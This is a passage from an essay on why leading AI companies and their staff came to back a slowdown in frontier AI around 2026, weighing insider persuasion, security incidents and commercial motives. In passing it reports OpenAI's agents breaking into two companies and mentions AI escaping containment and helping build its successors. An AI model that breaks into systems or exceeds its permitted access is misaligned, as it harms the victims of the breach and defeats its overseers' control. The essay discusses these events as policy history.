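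The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* are better evidence. Viktoriya Krakovna, who helped found the Future of Life Institute and promote its 2015 letter, signed as a research scientist at Google. Rohin Shah and Evan Hubinger also signed, as did Joe Carlsmith of Anthropic, who linked to his essay *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* instead of commenting. At least five of the signatories had also signed the 2023 extinction statement. Two of them, Anca Dragan and Dawn Song, were Berkeley professors when they signed that statement and vice presidents at Google and Meta by 2026.

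Amodei describes one way concern about safety can spread between companies. When a candidate accepts a job at Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after hearing this from a few people. thezvi likes the idea but points out that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may exaggerate how much the practice mattered to them.

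Sympathetic insiders may explain why the companies responded to what happened in 2026, but they don't explain why the companies responded only then. Many of these people had worked there for years while the companies trained larger and larger models. Amodei and Altman accepted in May 2023 that AI might cause extinction, but did not say for more than three years that it should be developed more slowly. Anthropic even dropped its promise to pause in February 2026, while its safety staff were still there.

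About 96 percent of staff at the three companies had not signed the letter, though most of them may never have thought about it, and some sell software. The letter shows that a slowdown had become easier to discuss at these companies, but not that most of their employees wanted one.

### Did the incidents do the persuading?

If incidents persuaded people whom neither message had reached, those people should have changed their positions after the incidents and cited the incidents as the reason. The change should also have been largest among people who had not worried before.

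Altman's statements fit the timing best. He described the breach as a personal shock, and it led directly to OpenAI's pause. Amodei gave the attack as one of his two reasons in September. thezvi said that before the attack he would have thought forcing a slowdown premature, and that afterward OpenAI in particular might need to stop and fix severe problems.

However, none of these people was new to the subject. Altman had considered a halt to AI development as early as 2015. The fact that an attack frightens someone who already believes AI could cause extinction is weak evidence of how it affects someone who doesn't. Engagious's tests suggest that the story can also move ordinary listeners, but the script they heard also explained what the story meant.

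In their own explanations, several employees pointed to a different kind of event, the rapid progress they saw at work. A Google engineer who had spent three years testing what AI can do called the recent pace a shock. Alex Cloud of Anthropic wrote that a year earlier he had written his own code and asked Claude for suggestions, but now he gave instructions and Claude ran the experiments. At least 50 of the 70 signatories who left a public comment did not name the Hugging Face attack, although OpenAI had disclosed it only a week earlier. They may have avoided it out of tact, or because some of them worked for the company responsible. More likely, many had been worried for longer than a week. Collecting over a thousand signatures at competing companies takes time, so the organizers had probably started before the disclosure.

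This may be why Anthropic spoke up in June, before any AI had escaped containment. Its staff could watch AI taking over their own jobs, and it was becoming routine for a system to help build its successor, a danger that safety researchers had described for years. That kind of evidence persuades insiders long before it reaches anyone else, but a senator would have seen only a company boasting about its product.

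Incidents also failed to persuade some people who certainly knew about them. Trump dismissed the danger after a summer of discussion with AI companies about it. Zuckerberg took safety seriously enough to delay a model but didn't conclude that the whole industry should slow down. Holly Elmore warned that an accident persuades only people who are ready to recognize it. That seems about right for these two, though she was writing mainly about the public.

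### Commercial interest

Some critics think that persuasion did little to make a slowdown acceptable. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that the race is dangerous and doesn't insist that Amodei's worry is fake. But he points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei, its chief executive, proposed slowing everybody down. The leading company has more to gain from a slower race than the companies behind it do, and a company about to face regulation would rather help write the rules.

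If commercial interest were the whole explanation, the leading companies should have supported pacing and those behind should have opposed it. Zuckerberg's lack of enthusiasm fits, since Meta was not among the leaders. But Musk's company was also behind, and he endorsed the essay within hours, though he interpreted it in a way that would not have required him to give anything up. Commercial interest also doesn't explain well why some employees asked for an indefinite ban to be available as an option, since a ban could make their shares worthless. It is still a good reason to wait until a company gives something up before concluding that its leaders have been persuaded.

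Alberto gives a related reason for the timing. He thinks that by September two American companies were so far ahead that a slowdown no longer seemed likely to give China the lead. A leader who had feared the danger all along might say so only once it was safe to do so. In that case, neither the campaigners nor the attack changed anyone's beliefs about AI.

### What waiting cost

Both the evidence and the request changed between 2023 and 2026. In 2023 campaigners asked for an immediate pause, and company heads refused. In July 2026, after much more alarming evidence, employees asked for the ability to slow down later, and company heads agreed. Someone who favors waiting can fairly say that the request succeeded only when the evidence was strong. But nobody made the July request in 2023, so it is impossible to say whether company heads would have accepted it then. The May 2023 statement suggests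 they might have, since they were willing to sign a frightening statement that didn't require them to stop.

Amodei's September essay is the best evidence that the later date mattered, because he asked for an actual slowdown and Altman, his main competitor, agreed. But Altman's specific commitment was to let in evaluators.

Waiting delayed some of the tools needed for a slowdown. The 2023 signatories wanted to use a six-month pause to write shared safety protocols, and they wanted governments to build regulatory agencies and track large concentrations of computing power. In 2026 the companies' own employees complained that the world lacked the tools to control the pace of AI, some of which the pause was supposed to produce. OpenAI's agents had already broken into two companies when Dawn Song, explaining why she had signed, wrote that the ability to pace AI can't safely be invented in the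 middle of a crisis.
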